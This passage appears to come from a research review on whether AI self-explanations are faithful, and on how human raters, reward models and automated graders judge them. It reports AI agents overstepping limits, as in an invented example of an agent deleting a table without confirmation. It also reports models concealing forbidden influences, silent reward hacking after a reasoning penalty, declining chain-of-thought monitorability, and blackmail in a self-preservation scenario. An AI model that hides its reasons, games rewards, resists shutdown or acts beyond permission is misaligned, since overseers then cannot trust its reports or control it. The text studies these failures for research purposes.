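The explanations scored high for factual correctness even though they all supported wrong answers. A model can argue for a second-best answer without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. When GPT-4 Turbo checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations of everyday questions, it found selective evidence in 79. But the researchers had told the models not to acknowledge that other options were possible, so we can infer little from this about what models do unprompted. A rater who checks each statement in such an explanation will still miss the problem, just as a rater could confirm every word of an account that names only the ticket.

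Raters may also accept an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a user's own criteria can steer decisions even when inaccurate. An explanation can match someone's beliefs without being flattering, and flattery itself doesn't seem to convince people, since flattering explanations generally earned less trust than neutral ones in *When AI Persuades*.

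Prior belief had some effect on the common-sense ratings. An answer that started one point higher than another was still about half a point higher after raters saw an argument. Palta and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the initial judgment. Part of the narrowing could be chance, because an average of five people's ratings is noisy, and unusually high or low averages tend to move back towards the middle when other people rate the same answer. The averages also describe groups, so they don't show whether an argument agreed with a particular rater's beliefs.

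The best-supported explanation for why people miss wrong answers is that they lack expertise. Participants in *When AI Persuades* trusted wrong answers much less than right ones when questions were easy (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more when questions were hard. People with a master's degree trusted wrong answers 0.59 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 for people with less formal education. Some of these differences are less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the researchers treated each person's 40 ratings as if they came from different people.

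Expertise does not fully protect people, however. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with different kinds of AI help. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation seemed to do more harm than good.

In the study by Levy and colleagues, people were no better at working out what had influenced a model if they had a scientific or technical background, had more education or used AI more often. The maths was easy for everyone, so knowing more maths couldn't help. Participants lacked knowledge of how each model used its own text. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful unless they already understand the model.

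These studies show that people can find an explanation convincing when it supports a wrong answer, and that people are poor at guessing which parts of a text influenced a model. Either problem could exist even if norms had no effect on anyone's judgment. Some studies varied style or measured education, but none varied whether a cause was rare, forbidden or controllable, so they can't separate causal selection from the other reasons for raters' mistakes. They are not evidence that people prefer self-explanations that name abnormal causes.

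### Rating two explanations of the deleted table

The agent explained the deletion in two sentences, one naming the line in the ticket and the other naming the missing confirmation. Both are true and about equally fluent. The table lists circumstances that should make a rater prefer each one, but nobody has tested these predictions on explanations of this kind.

| Feature | Favors naming the line | Favors naming the missing confirmation |
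|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Few tickets contain such a line | The agent nearly always asks |
| Rules | Customers may not give the agent instructions | The agent must ask before deleting anything |
| Control | The rater can edit the ticket template | The rater can change the agent's permissions |
| Prior belief | The rater thinks the agent is reliable | The rater thinks the agent is reckless |
| Knowledge | The rater has only this log | The rater has seen many of the agent's logs |
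| Style | The explanation quotes the ticket | The explanation gives a count of earlier unconfirmed commands |

The predictions about rarity and rules have the best support, and the one about control has less. The last three rows are loosely based on research into ratings of AI answers.

For the incident as it happened, most raters would probably prefer the sentence about the ticket, as the psychology predicts. But that preference would be poor evidence of causal selection, because a rater who didn't care about rarity might choose the same sentence simply because the log shows it is true. A single log can't show that the agent usually skips confirmation.

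If the company had required confirmation, the rule would favor the other sentence. A rater might also find that sentence more convincing because the agent admits a fault, which people may take as a sign of honesty. If raters switched from one sentence to the other, an observer couldn't tell which reason caused the switch.

An experiment could separate the effect of abnormality from that of fluency by giving every rater the same log and the same two sentences, and varying only a short note about how many tickets contain such a line. Since the sentences never change, fluency couldn't account for a difference in ratings. Assigning the notes at random would spread prior beliefs and expertise evenly across the groups. Raters should score both sentences, because both formal models predict a larger change for the habit than for the line.

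Researchers could test whether raters notice a false explanation by keeping the log and both sentences the same but using an agent that deletes the table even when the line is missing from the ticket. Raters who had only the log could not know this. If they gave the sentence about the ticket the same high score, their approval would not be evidence of whether the line had made a difference.

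## Training and automated grading based on human approval

Developers also use ratings to train models, so a preference that raters share can shape what a model writes. If raters like explanations that name the abnormal cause, training could teach a model to name it even when another factor matters more. No study has tested this whole process. There is fairly good evidence that training on ratings passes raters' preferences on to models, but it comes from studies of other kinds of preference.

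### How training amplifies a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has three stages. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they pick. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and that models therefore learn to sound confident.

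Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare the two sentences about the deleted table and choose the one about the ticket 60% of the time. Reward models usually assume that

odds of choosing A over B = e^(r_A − r_B)

where r is a response's score. Odds of 60 to 40 give the ticket sentence a lead of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training then pulls the model towards high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to where it started. In the ideal solution,

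new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the model began by writing each sentence half the time and β is 0.1, a common setting, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would name the ticket 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the other sentence in 40% of comparisons. With β at 1, it would name the ticket only 60% of the time. Real training is more complicated, but the formula has no term for whether a sentence is faithful.

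A reward model has access only to the text of an explanation, so it can't check how the model reached its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to score plausible-sounding explanations above faithful ones. As a result, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a model rewarded for plausible-looking reasoning learns to produce it regardless of how it reached its answer.

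Causal selection may have less influence than the calculation suggests, because raters usually compare whole responses, and the cause a response names is a small part of what they judge. A preference about causes might have little effect compared with preferences about correctness, tone and length.

### When the reward model can't see what drove the answer

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the later steps by giving a model useful information it was forbidden to use. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solved multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt contained a "math book" that included the problem's solution, along with an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In the other, the model chose a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

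To find out whether the model had used the forbidden information, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention using the information, but the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the information was there.

The model broke the rule before any further training. Having the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but raised the share of explanations that mentioned the solution by only 1.6 points. The reward model then encouraged the model to hide its use of the solution by scoring correct answers lower when the explanation disclosed that use.

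Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 responses. Accuracy in algebra rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while mentions of the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the accuracy gain came from picking correct answers, since the advantage of having the solution narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0. For pronouns, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while mentions of stereotypes rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

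They then had the reward model rank ten responses to each prompt and trained the model to favor the top one over the bottom one. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the model's most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 sampled responses. The rows marked "with evidence" show the results of a remedy explained below the table.

| Training | Algebra, single | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
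|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model, text only | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller reward model, with evidence | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model, text only | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger reward model, with evidence | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training with the larger reward model increased unfaithful explanations in all four columns. Training with the smaller one increased them in algebra but reduced them for pronouns, so the harm depends on what a particular reward model scores highly. Some of the changes are tiny. The rise from 24.8% to 25.7% in algebra, for example, is about two of the 254 test problems.

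The measure contains some noise. If the original model got at least 24.8% of problems right only when it had the solution, but its accuracy rose by just 18.1 points, it must have got at least 6.7% right only when the solution was missing. Some answers probably changed only because the prompt changed.

As a remedy, the researchers gave the reward model information about what had caused the answer. They ran the original model again without the forbidden information. If a correct or stereotypical answer disappeared, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the solutions or a stereotype. The reward model could then penalize the violation even when the explanation did not disclose it. This lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in every comparison with the text-only versions. For pronouns, the rate fell below the original model's, but for majority answers in algebra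 it stayed above.

A simpler version added the admission whenever the answer changed at all, so nobody needed to know the right answer. It worked about as well for pronouns, but slightly increased unfaithful explanations in algebra with the larger reward model.

The remedy would be harder to apply to the invented database incident. A team could easily run the agent on the same ticket without the line about "stale" records, but removing the agent's habit of skipping confirmation might take a new training run or different instructions. If the team tested only the line, the reward model would learn that the line mattered but nothing about the habit. Because someone has to choose which factors to test, causal selection could influence the remedy too. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good altered prompts, and they tested it in only two settings.

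Their results also suggest that reward could counteract abnormal inflation. The model broke a rule by using the solutions, so an observer who knew this would probably name their use as the cause of the correct answer. But the reward model gave lower scores to responses that admitted using them, because it was grading the model's conduct as well as its explanation. Similarly, if the company had required confirmation, raters might agree that skipping it caused the deletion and still mark down a response that admits to skipping it. Training would then teach the agent to name the ticket as the cause, although the raters themselves would have named the agent.

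### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google applied a similar pressure by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage, which describes the run as small and "not part of any production model", so it was not the training of Gemini 4 Argon itself.

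Over the run, features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have thought that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent and 89 open), there were 126 at the end (about 46 silent and 80 open). Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, so the vocabulary changed much more than the number of open hacks. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

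Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. However, hiding the reasoning may not always be enough to keep it monitorable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that in two of its three training environments, reasoning became harder to monitor even when the reward depended only on task success. Adding pressure to evade a monitor made monitoring harder in all three.

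Google's result shows that penalizing a model for stating its reasons can lead it to stop stating them while still acting on them. The result isn't evidence about causal selection, because the penalty discouraged any mention of a shortcut, and no person or grader was choosing between a rare cause and a common one.

### Do language models select causes as people do?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. This might remove the bias in human causal selection, but automated graders with the same bias would apply it to far more explanations than any team of raters could read.

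Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *MoCa*. They collected 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgment, including the story of the professor and the pen. Twenty-five people answered yes or no when asked whether a given person or event caused each outcome. On average, they were 25 percentage points more likely to say yes when the event was abnormal.

The models of the time differed. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 favored abnormal events as causes even more than people did, while smaller models didn't favor them. People gave more weight to broken rules than to rare events, as did GPT-4 and the first Claude model, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the reverse. At a company that required confirmation, people would probably blame the agent, but an automated grader like those two might have blamed the rare line in the ticket.

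The models' agreement with people was poor overall. GPT-4 did best, matching the human verdict of yes, no or ambiguous on 43.1% of the stories, compared with 34.7% for always answering no. The averages combine conjunctive and disjunctive stories, so they can't show whether any model produced abnormal deflation.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, whereas its predecessor, text-davinci-002, learned from human instructions. When selecting causes, text-davinci-002 gave more weight to rules, as people do, while text-davinci-003 gave more weight to rarity. Training on human approval may therefore change how a model selects causes without making it more like people. But this evidence comes from one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

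These models are now obsolete, and newer studies have mostly measured something else. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 11 tasks in which two independent causes could each produce an effect. When people learn that one cause was present, they don't lower their estimate of the other as much as they should, and they tend to treat independent causes as if they were linked. Most of the models showed neither bias and followed the stated rules more closely than people did. This gives reason to doubt that current models copy every human habit of causal reasoning, but the tasks didn't vary whether a cause was rare or forbidden.

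Other recent work compares models' judgments of responsibility with people's. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini matched people's judgments in 62.8% of cases where someone had intended the outcome, but only 42.0% of cases where nobody had. The two groups contain different stories, so the difference in intention may not explain the gap. Models also agreed with people much less when one party commanded another or answered for another's actions. The same problem could affect judgments about the responsibility of an agent and its developer. In medical cases, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models and people agreed almost completely about patients' responsibility for their behavior, but models without extended reasoning held patients less responsible for the consequences than people did.

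Some researchers want models to judge causes more like people do. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists normality, causal structure and intention among the factors such a model must take into account. This could help a model talk to users, but a grader built that way would miss the same errors as human annotators, so comparing its verdicts with theirs wouldn't reveal those errors.

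A test of current models should use new stories. The ones in *MoCa* come from published papers, so a recent model's training data may include both the stories and the findings.

### Graders that accept a plausible explanation

There is better evidence that plausible explanations can mislead automated graders. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main test, part of a benchmark called JUPE, had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

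| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Adding a plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, and adding a reasoning trace lowered it by 13.8 points. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective. When a model had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing no explanation, it accepted the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases after seeing a plausible explanation.

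Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to test whether graders became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or required less evidence to accept any answer. They found a clear shift towards acceptance, but no clear change in the average ability to tell right from wrong. The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because accepting more right answers made up for most of the extra wrong ones.

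The graders were responding to text that supported the particular answer. Generic filler that could accompany any answer made them slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. On a set of easy questions, persuasive explanations lowered the graders' rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%, even though the graders answered 93.2% of those questions correctly by themselves.

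Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected *more* wrong answers when given explanations, though Luna became more accepting on a second dataset. The open models had the largest drops, averaging about 20 points. Telling graders to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves before grading, helped on average, but the conservative instruction made one model slightly worse.

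Human raters make a different mistake. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, arguments for an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers but lowered their ratings of right ones. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a team that replaces human raters with models may be exchanging one kind of error for another.

Preference training depends on how responses to the same prompt rank against each other. If every response includes a plausible explanation and all their scores rise equally, the ranking stays the same. The shift in the JUPE result rewards a model for supplying an explanation that fits its answer, but it doesn't by itself reward an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one. Cai and colleagues didn't compare faithful and unfaithful explanations.

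Incomplete explanations may be a more direct concern. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted known steps from correct chains of reasoning and asked language models how complete the chains were. The models consistently rated the incomplete chains as more complete than they were. The agent's sentence about the ticket is also true but incomplete, so a grader with this weakness might not mark it down for leaving out the habit. But *C2-Faith* removed steps in an argument, and a missing cause may be easier or harder to notice.

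### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how normal the cited cause is and measures the reward. The experiment would be cheap to start, because several reward models are public and scoring a response takes seconds. Researchers could adapt the rating experiment proposed for people, in which only a note about how often tickets contain the line changes. A reward model would score both of the agent's sentences with each note, and the researchers would calculate

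effect of rarity = (r_line − r_habit when the line is rare) − (r_line − r_habit when it is common)

A positive result would mean that the reward model favors the line more when it is rare, as abnormal inflation predicts. Researchers could also test a version in which the line and a clean-up job were each enough to delete the table. If the reward model's scores follow the pattern of human causal judgments, making the line rarer should *lower* its score relative to the clean-up job's, which a general bias toward unusual details wouldn't explain.

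A reward model could fail this test even if raters would pass it, because it might never have learned how they respond to base rates. So raters should compare the same pairs of sentences too. If both the raters and the reward model showed the effect, the remaining step would be to train a model on those scores and see whether it names the rare line more often, including when the agent would have deleted the table without that line.

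## Testing explanations by changing the model or its input

Researchers can check human judgments about causes by editing the input, adding something to it that is meant to influence the model, or changing the model's written reasoning or internal state. In a related test, they check whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do in other cases.

### Editing the input

The simplest test edits one factor in the input. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers automated this for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions:

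1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and lists attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of every application, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes it or plays it down.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test compares how often the attribute turned a rejection into an acceptance with how often it did the reverse.
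5. Another model checks whether the tested model's reasoning cited the attribute when the decision changed.

The researchers counted an attribute as a hidden bias if it significantly affected decisions but the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the researchers added one sentence identifying the applicant as a member of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A rater who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

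The method found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as gender and race, and some they hadn't looked for, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. In hiring, the hidden effects were about 3 to 5 points. Detecting an effect that small takes hundreds of edited pairs, so a team that edits one log and reruns it once would probably miss it.

### Planting a known influence

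Researchers can also add an influence themselves and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues, who started this line of work in 2023, reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked (A), and accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the order of the options.

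In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. Sonnet judged that it did in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Young also used a second method, searching for keywords first and then having three other models judge the unclear cases.

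| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

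When Claude graded the reasoning, models were most likely to acknowledge the hints that involved breaking a rule. People also tend to name a forbidden factor as the cause, but this result is weak evidence that models share that tendency, because the hint about unauthorized access also told the model to use the information, and the ranking of hints by how often models acknowledged them changes with the grading method. For the hint about a professor's opinion, the keyword method counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion.

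The rates also differ between studies. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the grading was looser. People who read only a model's final answer would see the hint mentioned much less often. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

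An agent usually reads tickets through a software tool, which may also affect what it records. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in data that a tool returned. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to suit the user when the same text came from a tool. The share of answers that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them, but for four of those seven, this was mostly because they got worse at reporting cues in the user's message. If the result carries over to the database incident, the agent would be less likely to record that it acted on the line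 in the ticket than if an engineer had typed the same line to it directly.

A planted influence doesn't always work. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) used prompts designed to make models flatter users, encourage dependence or invent memories. Another model judged that only 61.4% of the replies showed the intended behavior. Researchers therefore need to check whether the influence worked in each case, as Young did by counting only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

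*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, even when the hint changed the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to look more closely at one option and find a good argument for it. Both the hint and the argument would then have contributed to the answer. Reasoning that gave only the argument would be incomplete but not necessarily false, like an account of the deletion that names only the ticket.

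### Removing or resampling a reasoning step

Researchers can test how a sentence in a model's reasoning affects the outcome by removing it, as Levy and colleagues did with maths problems. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a more thorough method, cutting the reasoning off just before a sentence and having the model continue from there 100 times. They compared the outcomes when the model wrote something different with those when the original sentence stayed. Models often bring a removed idea back a few sentences later, so the researchers kept removing it until it no longer reappeared.

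They applied this to a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. The models' reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In all four models, these sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

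An investigator reading this reasoning might well pick the sentence about survival as the cause, since it states a motive and rejects a moral norm. The test suggests that the sentence was not the cause. The motive may still have mattered, because a model could respond to a threat in the prompt without writing about its survival.

The method also needs many samples. *Thought Anchors* (2025) warns that a similar measure becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the new sentences differ in meaning from the original.

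Sometimes no single step in a model's reasoning causes its answer. Macar and colleagues collected reasoning in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They then gave the opening sentences to the same model without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seemed to work through many small choices, such as writing "Wait", which often signals a second look, 30% less often. An annotator asked to mark one decisive step in such a text would have no right answer.

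### Changing internal activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, they found a pattern that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The swap should not have had this effect if the researchers had been wrong about what the pattern did.

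This kind of test could in principle be used on the agent's habit of skipping confirmation, which isn't part of any ticket. Researchers would have to find the activations that lead to the habit and change them. But the Dallas experiment took a lot of human work for one prompt, and the researchers found the patterns using a second model trained to imitate the first.

Natural language autoencoders are meant to make a model's activations easier to read. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

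Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test without explaining anything. Suppose the description is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" might be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. They also cite a result from the method's developers at Anthropic, who removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false claims on a related topic harmed it more than removing unrelated false claims. This suggests that wording close to the right topic can raise the score even when the claim is false.

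The developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. In one case, they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such checks but think they are least available when overseers most need them, such as when a model might be hiding an objective. For labelling, it would be reasonable to use these descriptions to suggest causes, but not to determine which labels are correct.

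### Predicting what the model will do

An intervention test shows whether a factor made a difference, but overseers also want to predict what the model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing explanations by how well people can use them to predict a language model's answers to related questions, which it called "counterfactual simulatability". In one example, GPT-4 said that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

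On yes-or-no questions, people who used explanations to predict a model's answers were right about 80% of the time. When the researchers made models explain answers they hadn't chosen, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the model's answers. This is some of the most direct evidence that asking people whether an explanation seems plausible is a poor substitute for testing it.

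But people might have predicted many of those answers without an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared predictions made with and without one. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of related questions. For most of the data, the second question in a pair described another real case that differed from the first in at most two details, such as the patient's age.

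Five other language models served as the observers. Each saw the tested model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanations have fixed 9 of every 30 wrong predictions, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain ranged from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

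Any sensible explanation of the same answer might provide part of the benefit. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
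| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. However, the borrowed explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, so an outsider who knew the question and the answer could have supplied most of what the observers learned.

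Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, leading all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. But the models' explanations didn't generally hide socially sensitive factors. When the models predicted income, their explanations were more often misleading if education or occupation had changed, but not if race or sex had.

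People may benefit less than the observers in that study did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to 700 follow-up questions before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% on the scale that Mayne and colleagues use. That is about 14 more correct predictions, which could be due to chance. Yet participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language-model judges in the same study improved by about 15 to 31 points, but they could decline to guess, which may have lowered their starting scores.

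The result also depended on the choice of follow-up questions. People's accuracy rose by 6 points on questions that added background facts but fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions with and without explanations in the same way, so its results should depend on that choice too.

### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on edited inputs suit language models, partly because edited text can be unnatural. A model may refuse to answer it, or respond to its oddness instead of the factor under test. Macar and colleagues found a similar problem with edited reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had written itself sometimes prevented it entirely. An unnatural edit can therefore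 make an important factor look irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using real cases. A team could do the same by replacing the line about "stale" records with a line from another ticket.

Models also give different answers on different runs, and a missing comma can change an answer. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly to measure the variation between runs, and estimated that this randomness alone would limit the gain from its explanations to 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%. For Gemma 3 27B, it accounts for about a seventh. To deal with sensitivity to wording, a team could also make edits that shouldn't matter, and take an effect seriously only if it is clearly larger than the effects of those edits.

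A third objection is that a model may ignore the input. Some models still classify the sentiment of a review after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that this can be evidence against an explanation that credits those words. But the model may have used those words when they were present and relied on something else only after they were removed. In such a disjunctive structure, where either factor is enough, researchers have to remove the factors together as well as separately.

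Mayne and colleagues also object that better models increasingly ignore planted influences, leaving nothing to measure. This hasn't happened with the open models Young tested, where hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average. The problem is a greater concern for the strongest models.

### Where causal selection returns

A test can only measure factors that someone thought of. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model that listed candidate causes was given only the applications. A similar method might find the line in the ticket, but it could not identify the agent's habit of skipping confirmation.

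The choice of test cases can also determine which cause appears to have the larger effect. In the version of the database incident where any of ten different lines can lead to a deletion, each line appears in a tenth of tickets, independently of the others, and the agent skips confirmation 90% of the time. One engineer tests copies of the original ticket, changing only whether the line about "stale" records is present and including it in a tenth of the copies to match its usual rate. Another engineer tests a random sample of real tickets. Both measure the line's effect by comparing tickets with and without it, and the habit's effect by comparing an agent that always skips confirmation with one that always asks.

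| Test set | Effect of the line on deletions | Effect of the habit on deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original ticket | 90 points | 10 points |
| Random sample of real tickets | 35 points | 65 points |

Only this line can lead to a deletion in the copies, but in the real tickets the other nine lines still cause deletions 55% of the time when this one is missing. The habit's effect also depends on how often the line appears. If the first engineer had put it in every copy, the effect would have been 100 points instead of 10.

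Testing on the copies is more useful for finding out why this ticket went wrong, and testing on the real tickets is more useful for deciding whether to trust the agent with another database. But someone who already thinks the ticket caused the failure will probably build a test around the ticket, and the results will seem to confirm that view.

### A labelling procedure

Teams could reduce the influence of causal selection on their labels by asking which cause matters only at the end:

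1. List all the candidate causes, including habits, permissions and training as well as parts of the input. People who know the system should add to a list that a language model generates, because each may overlook different causes.
2. Measure the effect of changing each cause, alone and in combination, over repeated runs. Record how often each cause occurs and which test cases the team used.
3. Give raters these results and the proposed explanations, and ask them to predict what the model will do in new cases. Include a group that sees no explanation.
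4. Ask which cause to report, and state who will use the answer and for what.

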